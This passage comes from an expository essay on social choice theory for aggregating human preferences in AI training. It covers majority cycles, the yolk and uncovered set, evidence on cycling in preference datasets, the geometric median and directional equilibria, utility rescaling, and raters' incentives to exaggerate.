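McKelvey showed that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre. This follows from the limit on single votes. Suppose y is more than 4r farther out than x. Anything y beats is at most 2r closer to the centre than y, so it is still more than 2r farther out than x, and x beats it too. Feld, Grofman and colleagues tightened the bound to 3.7r in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (1987). In the many configurations Miller examined by computer, the set's boundary was generally only 2r to 2.5r from the centre.

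For three people, even the exact uncovered set can be large. If their ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the uncovered set is the whole Pareto set. Feld and colleagues found that in other triangles, a corner belongs to the uncovered set only if its angle is at least 60 degrees. Ana's corner, at 90 degrees, meets this condition, but Chloe's (53) and Ben's (37) do not. Their method removes only a tiny tip at Chloe's corner and a larger one at Ben's, where it cuts off the last 1.8 units of the edge between Ana and Ben. For the group of five, by contrast, the 4r bound alone confines the uncovered set to within 0.76 units of the yolk's centre.

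The set matters because different procedures produce outcomes inside it. McKelvey's *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986) proves that the set contains the equilibrium outcomes of three institutional settings, including competition between two candidates and cooperation in a small committee. Outcomes can also stay within similar limits when voters think ahead instead of voting sincerely.

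### What happens to the yolk in larger groups

An AI developer may collect comparisons from hundreds or thousands of people, so it matters whether the yolk shrinks as a group grows. It shrinks if opinion is centred, meaning that less than half of the population lies beyond any line that misses the centre. In *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, Tovey (1990) proved that if ideal points are drawn independently from such a population, the yolk's radius almost surely falls to zero as the group grows, in any number of dimensions. Bell-shaped distributions and uniform distributions on a ball or cube meet this condition. For 600 people drawn uniformly from a square with sides of length 1, the radius has less than a 0.007% chance of exceeding 0.2.

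Simulations suggest that the radius shrinks much faster than this guarantee requires. Miller reports that the average radius with several hundred voters is about a quarter of what it is in most small groups. In larger groups, the radius seems to be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so quadrupling that number halves the radius.

Adding people does not shrink the yolk if they fall into separate camps. If a thousand people replaced each of Ana, Ben and Chloe, with the same ideal points, the yolk would still have a radius of 2, because any two camps would outvote the third. Tovey shows that in two or more dimensions, the yolk of a growing sample from a continuous distribution shrinks to nothing only if the distribution is centred. Tovey thinks it would be too optimistic to call the problem solved, citing small committees and evidence of a triangular pattern of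 opinion in the US Congress of the 1960s.

A near-even split into two camps can also cause problems. Miller plots 435 ideal points in two clusters, one of 218 and one of 217. The yolk is much larger than for an unclustered group of the same size, and it sits against the inner edge of the bigger cluster. If one person moved from the bigger cluster to the smaller, the yolk would move to the inner edge of the other cluster. A developer whose raters split almost evenly could get a very different centre by replacing a single rater.

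### Small steps instead of jumps

McKelvey's chains jump over median lines, and the second and third moves in the example are longer than the side of the triangle between Ana and Ben. Training, however, usually changes a model gradually. Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, studied gradual movement, where the outcome follows a continuous path and a majority supports every small stretch of it. Writers often treat the two results as one "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem", but how they differ depends on the number of dimensions.

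*Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (Schofield, 1984) shows that cycles among neighbouring points are impossible if the number of dimensions is at most the Nakamura number minus two. The *Nakamura number* is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. Under majority rule, it is 3 when there are three people or at least five, so the result rules out such cycles only in one dimension. With four people it is 4, so the result rules them out in two dimensions as well.

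In two dimensions, larger groups can cycle continuously, but only within a limited area. A majority that pulls the model towards a median line stops gaining once the model reaches the line, so that majority won't support crossing it. Miller concludes that continuous paths stay essentially within the Pareto set.

Continuous paths can go somewhat outside the triangle formed by Ana, Ben and Chloe. Out there, a tiny step wins only if it brings the model closer to the person whose direction lies between the other two. An outward path can therefore at most circle that person at a nearly constant distance. As different people take the middle position, these arcs join into a closed loop. This keeps a continuous path that starts inside the triangle within 6.83 units of the yolk's centre, however long it runs. By comparison, three jumps took the model 9.21 units away.

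A third dimension removes this barrier. Suppose that the third axis again measures the length of answers, that all three people want a length of 0, and that the model is at (2,2) on the other axes with a length of 5. Each proposal lengthens answers by 0.003 and shifts the model 0.01 units straight towards one side of the triangle. A shift towards the line between Ben and Chloe helps both of them more than the extra length hurts them, so they outvote Ana. Ten such steps, then six towards the Ana–Chloe line and eight towards the Ana–Ben line, bring the model back to (2,2). Every step has won by two votes to one, but answers are now 0.072 units longer, and all three people are worse off. The group can repeat the circuit indefinitely if the increases in length become smaller as the answers grow.

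So small steps alone do not protect a model whose behaviour varies in three or more respects, even if people agree about the third. This fits Schofield's finding, described in the previous section, that unbeaten directions become rare in three dimensions for groups with an odd number of people and in four for groups with an even number.

Small steps do slow outward movement, because one vote can increase the squared distance from the centre by at most 2rs in any number of dimensions. Feld and colleagues work through a case where the yolk has radius r = 1 and no proposal may move the outcome by more than s = 6 units. One vote can then add up to 2 units to the distance when the outcome is 2 units from the centre, but at most 0.58 at 10 units and 0.20 at 30. They suspected, but did not prove, that in two dimensions any such limit on step size would eventually stop outward movement.

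### From possible paths to actual votes

McKelvey's theorem establishes that the paths exist. It does not imply that voting will follow them, because it doesn't cover who makes proposals or why. Fiorina and Shepsle, in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, complained that this family of theorems had caused "much mischief" in political theory. Much of the trouble comes from treating the existence of a path as a prediction about how people will vote.

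If proposals came at random, a model far from the centre would usually drift back towards it. In two dimensions, at 20 units from the centre of a yolk of radius 2, a short outward step can win only if it is within about 6 degrees of sideways, while short inward steps win in almost every direction. This pull weakens as dimensions are added, because in many dimensions most random directions are nearly sideways.

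Leading a group along a path such as the one from (2,2) to (−4.1, −4.9) requires someone who knows everyone's preferences, chooses each proposal to fit them and faces no rival proposals. The voters must also act on gains as small as 0.05 units and not look ahead. A process in which one person controls the agenda may come close to meeting these conditions, but one in which anyone can propose (2,2) again does not. The theorem cannot establish how often real groups have cyclical preferences, which is an empirical question.

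## How often real preferences cycle

In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there is so much stability if majority rule is so prone to cycles. Crès and Tvede illustrate the puzzle with selfish people who divide a cake by majority vote. Everyone but one person could always gain by sharing out that person's slice, so a majority could overturn any division. Yet legislatures pass budgets every year and mostly leave them in place. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast attributed this stability to legislative rules. Another possibility is that real preferences seldom have the structure a cycle needs.

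### Cycles in the historical record

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles lay behind several turning points in American politics. Such claims are hard to check because legislators' full rankings aren't recorded. Mackie (2009), in *Multidimensional chaos*, derives a cycle from three voters' full rankings, but legislative records show only votes on the pairs that came up, and usually there was no vote on one of the pairs needed to show a cycle.

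A school-aid bill of 1956 shows the difficulty. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to withhold the money from segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. A majority had therefore voted for the amended bill over the original, and for passing nothing over the amended bill. Riker held that a majority would also have chosen the original bill over passing nothing, which would complete a cycle if everyone voted sincerely. But he suspected that opponents of school aid had backed the amendment to sink the bill.

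Other chapters of Mackie's book, *Democracy Defended*, dispute Riker's cases one by one. On the school aid bill, Mackie argues that the original version would probably have failed too. If so, having no bill was the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle. Riker's account also requires many supporters of school aid to have voted for an amendment that would defeat the bill. Mackie's reading is therefore more plausible, but both readings depend on a vote the House never held.

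Ranked ballots remove this guesswork because they show how each voter would choose between any two candidates they rank. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The share was 74% in 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. These figures do not count cycles directly, because a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, and a cycle can exist among the losing options.

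Election data also provide little evidence about whether a core exists, because an election compares only a handful of candidates. Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences produce no core, but (2,2) would be a Condorcet winner if their only options were (2,2), (8,0) and (8,6).

### Committees in the laboratory

Experiments can match the theory's conditions more closely because the researcher sets the preferences. In 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had five-person committees choose from a two-dimensional space of options. They paid each member according to where the final choice lay relative to that member's assigned ideal point. Any member could propose a change, and the committee kept voting until a majority chose to stop.

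When the assigned preferences had a core, the committees' choices gathered near it, especially when the payments were large. The choices still clustered when the preferences had no core, and Fiorina and Plott suspected that some theory not yet identified would explain the pattern.

The uncovered set, described in the previous section, is a good candidate for a stable target. William Bianco and colleagues tested it in 2008 with groups of five, who voted by computer, and groups of 35, who voted on paper. Most outcomes fell in or near the uncovered set, and when the researchers moved the voters' ideal points, the outcomes moved with the set. Majorities still overturned earlier choices, but the new choices mostly stayed in or near the set.

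In these committees, any member could make proposals, and a majority could end the session once it had a tolerable result. So the experiments don't show what would happen if one person chose every comparison.

### People who cannot rank every pair

Crès and Tvede offer a different answer to Tullock. People often cannot say which of two options they prefer, and in Crès and Tvede's model, undecided voters vote for the status quo. As described earlier, a majority equilibrium exists in two dimensions if each person's acceptable moves all lie within 60 degrees of some direction.

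To turn that angle into a threshold, suppose someone supports a proposal only if it is at least 13.4% closer to their ideal point than the status quo is. Every move they accept then lies within 60 degrees of the direct route to their ideal point. For three people, the stable choice is the *Fermat point* of their triangle, where the lines to the three ideal points meet at 120 degrees. For Ana, Ben and Chloe it is about (1.39, 1.50), and no two of them would accept the same move away from it. The three votes that moved the model 9.21 units from the centre of the yolk would all have failed under this threshold, because none brought anyone in the majority more than about 4% closer to their ideal point.

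Larger groups may need far less hesitation. Crès and Tvede placed voters' ideal points at random on a circle and calculated how selective the voters had to be for the circle's centre to be stable. The limit averaged 67 degrees for 50 voters and 80 degrees for 300, which correspond to thresholds of about 8% and 1.5%.

A very large number of dimensions can even help stability. Random ideal points then lie almost at right angles to one another as seen from the centre, so no single move suits many people well. For 100 voters, the average ideal point is stable at any angle below 84 degrees, which corresponds to a threshold of about half a per cent.

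Both results assume that opinion is spread evenly around a centre, so they don't apply to groups divided into a few separate camps.

### How often random rankings cycle

For AI answers, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With n answers and at least three raters,

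probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Each rater has a strict ranking of all the answers, so nobody's own judgements are cyclic, and every cycle comes from pooling.

In the simplest version, each rater independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. The constants are then the same for any number of raters. The proof divides the answers into separate groups of three. Three raters can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so each group has a 1 in 18 (5.6%) chance of one. The chance that no group has a cycle is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44% with 30 answers and about 90% with 120. Adding raters raises the chance of a cycle in each group towards 8.8%.

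The second version lets some answers be better than others. Each answer has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking by drawing the top answer with probability proportional to the weights, then drawing the next from those left, and so on. This is called the Luce model. If all the weights lie between A and B and there are m raters, the proof gives

probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − exp(−(A²/6B²)^m × (n − 2)/3)

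for every number of raters from three upwards except four, which needs a slightly different formula. The bound rises with the number of answers and weakens very quickly as raters are added. Even with equal weights, it takes about 450 answers to guarantee a 50% chance of a cycle among three raters, and about 126 million among ten.

Some of this weakness comes from the proof, which counts only one of the many ways a cycle can form, but some comes from the Luce model itself. In that model, the chance that a rater puts answer i above answer j is i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a majority of the population always prefers the answer with the larger weight, and the population's preferences never cycle. Cycles appear only because a small sample of raters can produce majorities that differ from the population's. If three answers have weights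 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and 101 raters do so less than 0.1% of the time.

Cycles persist in large groups only when weights are equal or nearly equal. Comparing more answers makes such near-ties more common, because all the weights must fit between the same two limits. This also explains Liu and colleagues' finding that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three raters, the probability of a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The probability still tends to zero if some raters have arbitrary preferences, as long as more than half follow the random model.

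Real raters share standards that random rankings leave out. If one answer to a medical question is wrong, most people who notice will reject it, whatever they think about tone. Majorities on such pairs are large, so adding raters makes cycles rarer. Random rankings probably produce more cycles than real ones when the answers differ in accuracy or basic competence.

They can also understate how often cycles occur. If three equal camps ranked the answers as Ana, Ben and Chloe rank P, Q and R, there would be a cycle however many raters each camp had. So the bound of Liu and colleagues covers one kind of disagreement, and estimating how often cycles occur in practice requires data from people.

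### What data on AI answers can show

Researchers can count the cycles that pooling creates only if several people judge the same answers and reveal their preferences between every pair. Most public datasets do not meet both conditions. In PRISM, 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models, but each prompt has only one annotator, so the dataset contains no majority preferences between particular answers.

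*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. But each person picked a favourite from four answers and did not rank the rest. Suppose that four of ten people choose A, three choose B and three choose C. If their full rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the majorities form a cycle. If the three who choose B instead rank the answers B-A-C, A beats both rivals by seven votes to three. The dataset would record the same choices in both cases, so it could not show whether the majorities cycle.

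A dataset from OpenAI is better suited, because each participant ranked four answers to a prompt. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, a catalogue entry for it, lists 18,384 assessments of 1,078 prompts by 1,012 annotators, an average of 17 per prompt. Four answers can be grouped into threes in four ways, so pooling random rankings would produce about one cycle of three answers for every three prompts. A much lower count would mean that people's preferences are more orderly than random rankings. No such count appears to have been published for this dataset, and there seems to be no other direct measurement of how often pooling creates cycles among answers to the same prompt.

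The closest evidence concerns whole models. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes can be pooled for each pair of models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in its selection, even though the models did not fit a single consistent ordering. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting methods to 33,000 conversations from the site, covering 20 models. One method found a cycle among low-ranked models, while three others put those models in order.

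A cycle in such data may be due to sampling error. Twenty models form 190 pairs, with about 174 conversations per pair, so an even split in the population could easily appear as 54% to 46% in the sample. The voters also saw different prompts, so a cycle among models doesn't necessarily mean that preferences among answers to the same prompt cycle.

Finding a cycle does not show that cycles are frequent. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures, such as accuracy and running time, as voters choosing between models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subject areas tested, but only after searching every combination of three measures from a set of six.

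### How many dimensions?

People can disagree along several dimensions even if cycles are rare. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of such disagreement from a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each, three of which were written to express different values.

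The researchers placed participants on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. In every country, the scores had a single peak near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell in each of the four quadrants. Some of that spread must be chance, since each score averages only about seven choices, but the result still suggests that many people differ on both axes. A single central peak also favours stability more than separate camps would, because it is closer to the centred populations for which Tovey proved that the yolk shrinks.

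The survey cannot show how many dimensions there are, because Zhang and colleagues took the two axes from earlier research on global values. Estimating the number from ordinary preference data would also be difficult, because raters can reveal disagreement only on features that vary among the answers they see. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, on average, and one emphasising security only 30% of the time. People could therefore disagree strongly on these axes while the data showed little of that disagreement.

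### Inconsistent judges and models of cyclic preferences

One person's judgements can also be inconsistent, even before they are pooled with anyone else's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM and another dataset of human ratings and found that the typical annotator treated similar prompts inconsistently. This inconsistency adds noise that can create false cycles in pooled data, though it is not the same fault as a cycle.

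AI judges, which often replace human raters, produce cycles on their own. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) asked language models to compare long answers to the same question and checked groups of three answers for cycles. GPT-4o's choices were cyclic in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of complete groups of three, so even Gemini-2.5's rate was well below chance.

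Several groups have built preference models that can represent cycles, whatever causes them. The model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary score for each answer to a second part, which represents each answer as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. In the simplest form of this second part, one answer's advantage over another is the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. If three arrows are 120 degrees apart and the ordinary scores are equal, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a probability of about 70%.

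Huang and colleagues built the cycles used to test this model from existing ratings, rather than taking them from disagreements among people. They followed the method of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which switched the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. Such data can show that a model is able to learn a cycle, but not how often cycles occur in real preferences.

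On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of several answers, the combined model averaged 57.6% with a small base model, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary reward model. With a larger base model, the averages were 71.0% and 70.1%. These modest gains may not come from modeling cycles, because Huang and colleagues found that the part of the model intended for cycles may also have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

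Data preparation can hide cycles as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure that corrects or down-weights comparisons that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This is sensible if a careless rater caused the cycle, but if the cycle came from three groups with different, consistent preferences, the procedure removes evidence of their disagreement before training begins.

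## Adding preferences instead of counting votes

Majority voting can cycle because it ignores how much each person gains or loses. Over the three votes that move the model from (2,2) to (−4.1, −4.9), the total distance from the model to the three ideal points rises from 13.6 units to 17.3, 23.8 and then 31.1. A group that added up its members' gains and losses would have rejected all three proposals.

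Adding people's utilities gives every point in the behaviour space a single number, the group's total utility. If the space is bounded and utilities vary continuously, some point has the highest total. A process that accepts only changes that raise the total cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier point would lower the total. Each person pushes the model along the gradient of their own utility, and the model stops where these gradients sum to zero. Reward models also add preferences, but their totals are closer to Borda scores, which record how often an answer wins, than to sums of utilities.

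### Three resting points for the same three people

Where the pulls cancel depends on how a person's pull changes with distance, and rankings contain no information about that. Suppose first that it grows in proportion to distance, as it does if dissatisfaction is half the squared distance. At a point x, Ana's pull is then her ideal point minus x, and likewise for Ben and Chloe. These pulls add up to zero at the mean of the ideal points:

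((0 + 8 + 0)/3, (0 + 0 + 6)/3) = (2.67, 2)

Suppose everyone pulls with equal strength, so each person's dissatisfaction is the model's distance from their ideal point. Three equal pulls cancel at the Fermat point from the previous section, about (1.39, 1.50), so the model stops there. For a group of any size, the corresponding point is the *geometric median*, which has the smallest total distance to the ideal points. If the ideal points all lie on a line, it is the ordinary median.

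The third resting point comes from giving one person's utility more weight. If Ben's counts double, the mean moves to (4, 1.5). No finite weight can move the mean all the way to Ben's ideal point, but the geometric median reaches that point once Ben's weight is about 1.9, because Ana and Chloe's combined pull there is only 1.9.

| | Distance to Ana | Distance to Ben | Distance to Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
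| Mean (2.67, 2) | 3.33 | 5.70 | 4.81 |
| Geometric median (1.39, 1.50) | 2.05 | 6.78 | 4.71 |
| Mean with Ben counted twice (4, 1.5) | 4.27 | 4.27 | 6.02 |
| P (0, 2) | 2.00 | 8.25 | 4.00 |

Ana and Chloe are both closer to P than to any of the three resting points, so P would beat each of those points in a majority vote. The group would stay at a resting point only if it had agreed to decide by adding up preferences.

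### Directional equilibrium

Chung and Duggan (2018), in *Directional equilibria*, extend the geometric median to preferences that need not be Euclidean. Each person pulls along their own gradient with the same strength, and a *directional equilibrium* is a point x where the pulls cancel:

Σ ∇uᵢ(x) / ‖∇uᵢ(x)‖ = 0

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, and dividing the gradient by its length keeps the direction and discards the intensity. The formula is undefined for anyone whose ideal point is x, because their gradient there is zero, so they need a separate rule. In the Euclidean case, such a person can cancel a pull of up to one in any direction, so the model stays at x as long as the others' combined pull is at most one.

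Directional equilibria exist far more often than a core does. A fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one if the space is bounded and convex, the pulls vary continuously away from people's ideal points, and the combined pull at the edge never points straight out of the space. When preferences are Euclidean, a directional equilibrium is also in the Pareto set. If some move helped everyone, every pull would point partly in that direction, so the pulls could not cancel.

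A core point that meets Plott's condition is also a directional equilibrium, because equal pulls in opposite directions cancel pair by pair. But a directional equilibrium doesn't have to meet Plott's condition. The pulls of Ana, Ben and Chloe cancel at (1.39, 1.50), even though no two of them point in opposite directions.

The group of five shows the benefit of the weaker requirement. With Dev at (4,3) and Elif at (8,6), the core, the mean and the geometric median are all at (4,3). When Elif moves to (8,7), there is no longer a core and the mean shifts to (4, 3.2), but the geometric median stays at (4,3) because the other four people pull with a combined strength of 0.14, which Dev alone can resist. If Elif instead moves straight outwards to (12,9), only the mean changes, to (4.8, 3.6).

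Chung and Duggan also derive their equilibrium from a contest in which voters compete to shift the outcome locally. In such contests, the result depends on the cost of competing as well as on what people want. In Chowdhury's model of lobbying, the outcome settles at the median, the mean of all the ideal points or the mean of the extreme ones, depending on how sharply the utility and cost functions curve.

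### Getting there by small steps

A group can find a point where equal pulls cancel without knowing anyone's utility function. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking randomly drawn people, one at a time, to adjust a draft. The first person may move it anywhere within a set radius, the second may move the new draft up to half as far, the third up to a third as far, and so on. The radius shrinks slowly enough that the draft can still travel any distance, but fast enough that the effect of who happens to be drawn fades.

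The procedure works like stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most AI models. Each person's adjustment is a noisy estimate of the direction in which the whole population would gain. Because the procedure sets the length of each step, the adjustment shows the direction of a person's gradient but not its size. The procedure therefore leads Euclidean voters to the geometric median rather than the mean.

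Garg and colleagues prove that the draft converges in several cases when the population is large and its ideal points follow a smooth distribution. In three of these cases, it converges with probability one to the point with the lowest average dissatisfaction. In the first, dissatisfaction and the limit on each adjustment are both measured as straight-line distance. In the second, dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps on all the axes, and the limit applies to each axis separately. In the third, dissatisfaction is the largest gap on any axis, and the limit applies to the sum of the changes. If the limit applies to each axis separately and each person's utility splits into one part per axis, the draft converges to the median on each axis.

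For other preferences, under some continuity conditions, a draft that people move along their gradients is guaranteed to reach a directional equilibrium only if it settles. Except in special cases, it is not known whether the draft settles. With Euclidean preferences, the equal pulls add up to the gradient of a single total, and the process climbs that total, so it can't cycle. With more general preferences there may be no such total, so this argument doesn't rule out cycling.

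The researchers tested the procedure with more than 2,000 online workers, who adjusted the US federal budget for defence, healthcare, income tax, and a combined category of transportation, science and education. Three separate groups of about 200 people tested each of three kinds of limit, and each group worked from two starting points. The system averaged each batch of ten submissions before updating the draft, because the first few voters had too much influence in pilot runs.

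When the limit applied to each budget item separately, all six drafts quickly converged to the same budget. In every category except healthcare, the result almost matched the median of the ideal budgets that other workers had stated directly. With the straight-line limit, which corresponds to directional equilibrium, the two drafts within each group converged, but the three groups ended at two different budgets. With a limit on the sum of the changes, even drafts adjusted by the same people did not always converge. The researchers concluded that the shrinking radius probably had not stopped the drafts too early, because recent voters' movements almost cancelled out.

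This result counts against the geometric median as a practical target, at least for budgets. If the workers' preferences had been Euclidean, the straight-line version should have led the groups to nearly the same point, but their behaviour suggests they weren't. Many workers who were far from their ideal on some item moved it only a little, even when they could have moved it further without giving up changes to other items. Among those who wrote longer explanations of their choices, only about 40% used the full allowance in such cases. Garg and colleagues infer that people are nearly indifferent over large regions. People who are indifferent do not pull with equal strength, and the regions of indifference tend to be larger for items they care less about.

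### Voters who are only likely to choose the nearer option

Elections can also add preferences if voters are somewhat unpredictable. Suppose two candidates compete for the votes of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and each voter chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities in place of scores. When the candidates' positions are close together, a small move by one candidate changes each voter's probability of supporting that candidate by a quarter of the change in the voter's utility. A small move therefore gains a candidate expected votes exactly when it raises total utility. Once both candidates are at the position with the highest total utility, neither can gain expected votes with a small move.

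Coughlin and Nitzan (1981), in *Directional and local electoral equilibria with probabilistic voting*, prove general existence results for equilibria of this local kind. The results hold in any number of dimensions and need no special assumptions about concavity or symmetry among the voters, so they don't require anything like Plott's balance. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition*, show that an equilibrium exists in several dimensions for two parties with uncertain chances of winning, and give a search method that approximates it in a reasonable time.

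If utility is minus distance, a candidate at the geometric median (1.39, 1.50) can expect to beat one at P. Ana is almost equally likely to choose either, Chloe has a 67% chance of choosing P and Ben has a 19% chance, so P can expect 1.37 votes out of three. If each voter always chose the closer candidate, P would win by two to one. The geometric median therefore loses its protection against large moves as voters become more predictable. If differences in utility counted for ten times as much, Ana's slight preference for P would give her a 62% chance of choosing it, and P could expect 1.62 votes. Small moves away from the geometric median would still lose, but the large move to P would win.

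### The scale decides who counts

Adding different people's utilities requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can make any member of the majority cycle, P, Q or R, come out best. If dissatisfaction is distance, the totals are 14.25 for P, 15.50 for Q and 14.92 for R, so P is best. If it is squared distance, they are 88, 88.75 and 86.75, so R is best. If it is distance but Ben's counts 1.3 times as much as the others', Q is best. No set of votes could settle which scale to use, because every person's ranking is the same in all three calculations.

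Treating everyone's pull as equal is still a choice of scale, even though anyone can multiply their utility by ten without moving a directional equilibrium. It assumes that a tiny step in the direction a person prefers is worth the same to everybody. It also makes the result depend on the units of the axes. If a unit of bluntness counted twice as much as before for all three people, the geometric median would move from (1.39, 1.50) to (2.13, 0.96), while the mean would stay where it is.

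Another way to put people on a common footing is to rescale their utilities so that each person's have the same variance across all the options. This sounds fair, since nobody can gain influence merely by reporting larger numbers. Yet it can hand control to a person with one extreme wish. Suppose there are N possible behaviours, and one person is indifferent among all of them except a single behaviour z, to which they assign a utility of 1 instead of 0. The standard deviation of this person's utilities is √(N − 1)/N. Dividing by it turns the gap between z and everything else into

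N/√(N − 1), or roughly √N

With 10,000 behaviours, the gap is 100. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly from best to worst, the whole range after rescaling is √12, or about 3.5, however many options there are. So if 28 such people all put z last, they lose at most 97 in total when z is chosen, and the one person who wants z gets it. With a million behaviours, that person can override 288 opponents. The power comes from being indifferent to everything else, which puts all of the person's allotted variance on a single option. In the same way, someone who dreads one behaviour and cares about nothing else has something close to a veto over it.

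Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this, because no one person could then outweigh two people who share a favourite and put z at the bottom. But adding one terrible option to the list widens the range of utilities for whoever dreads it most, so rescaling shrinks that person's influence on every choice among the other options.

Ignoring intensity may be no safer. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a rule that lets a randomly drawn person decide, so that strong and weak preferences count alike. They prove that the welfare it achieves can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum. The worst case arises when one person or a small group cares intensely about something that almost everyone else mildly opposes. The rule then usually follows the mild preference and leaves the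 few much worse off. A method of adding preferences that gave those few proper weight would need a way to distinguish them from the person who wants z.

### Exaggeration

People who know that intensity counts have a reason to overstate it. If Ben falsely reports his ideal point as (24, −6), the mean of the three reported points is (8, 0), which is the point he actually wants. Any one person can move the mean to any point this way, however many others take part.

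The geometric median is much harder to manipulate, because a distant report pulls on it no harder than a near one. Ben's best lie, claiming an ideal point at about (8,1), moves the result from (1.39, 1.50) to (1.58, 1.98), which is only 0.06 units closer to Ben's real ideal. More generally, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that no coordinated minority can move the geometric median wherever it likes.

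El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that the protection is incomplete. For any factor, however large, there is some arrangement of ideal points in which lying gets a person closer to their ideal by more than that factor. Such arrangements are unusual. For a large population drawn from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, they show that the gain is limited by how unevenly the total distance to people's ideal points rises around the geometric median. If total distance curves at most 1.5 times as sharply in one direction as in any other, honesty leaves a person at most about 1.5 times as far from their ideal as the best lie would. If it curves equally in all directions, the relative advantage of lying disappears.

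The bound is weaker when opinions are spread out mainly along one polarised dimension, and weaker still for people who care most about that dimension. In the researchers' analysis, the best lie is to report a point nearer to the line along which the others disagree. If many people do this, the reports become even more polarised and the incentive to lie grows. The researchers suggest weakening everyone's pull along the polarised dimensions before computing the median, but they don't establish how to find the right correction or whether one always exists.

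Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters comparing AI answers gain by exaggerating their preferences if they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and each rater has the same share of influence on every question. The more a rater exaggerates, the more they gain, without limit. Someone who would honestly choose an answer 73% of the time therefore does best by choosing it every time. If all raters did this, misreporting would no longer help, but their choices would show only which answer they preferred and not how strongly, which is what adding preferences was meant to capture. The researchers do not consider manipulation a major problem for today's chatbots but expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

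### Measuring what decisions do to people

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose choosing a model by its effects on the people it serves. They describe each decision the model will face by how two options differ in features such as the number of years a kidney patient has waited. Each person attaches a weight to every feature, and their utility is the weighted sum. The baseline is a model that picks at random. If a brisk answer is worth 2 units more to Ana than a sympathetic one, a model that picks the brisk answer 75% of the time gives her 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5 units more than the baseline. A model that picks it 25% of the time gives her 0.5 units less.

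Averaging over all decisions gives an *impact vector*, which records how far the model's choices shift each feature. A person's welfare is the sum of these shifts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. The possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat faces, and total welfare is highest at one of its corners, where the model always takes whichever side has the greater total utility. This differs from the compromises that Ana, Ben and Chloe reach, because with utilities of this form nobody has an ideal amount of a feature, so a person who likes brisk answers always wants more of them.

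The advantage of the approach is that a developer can write social objectives as explicit limits. For example, a *welfare floor* requires that no one end up below a stated level. The best model under such floors maximises a weighted total of welfare, with more weight on the people who would otherwise fall below them. A second limit restricts how much welfare everyone else may lose to accommodate one person, by reducing that person's weight. If set strictly, it would stop the person who wants z. A third lets people accept a personal loss if society's gain is large enough in proportion.

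The researchers applied the method to people's choices in four domains:

- In kidney allocation, respondents made about 400 choices each between patients who differed in five respects.
- In food distribution, 19 people involved with a charity made 45 choices each about which recipients should get donated food.
- In the Moral Machine, an online collection of trolley problems, participants chose which of two groups of characters to save, out of 20 types.
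- For chatbot answers, 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset chose between answers that the researchers reduced to 15 interpretable features.

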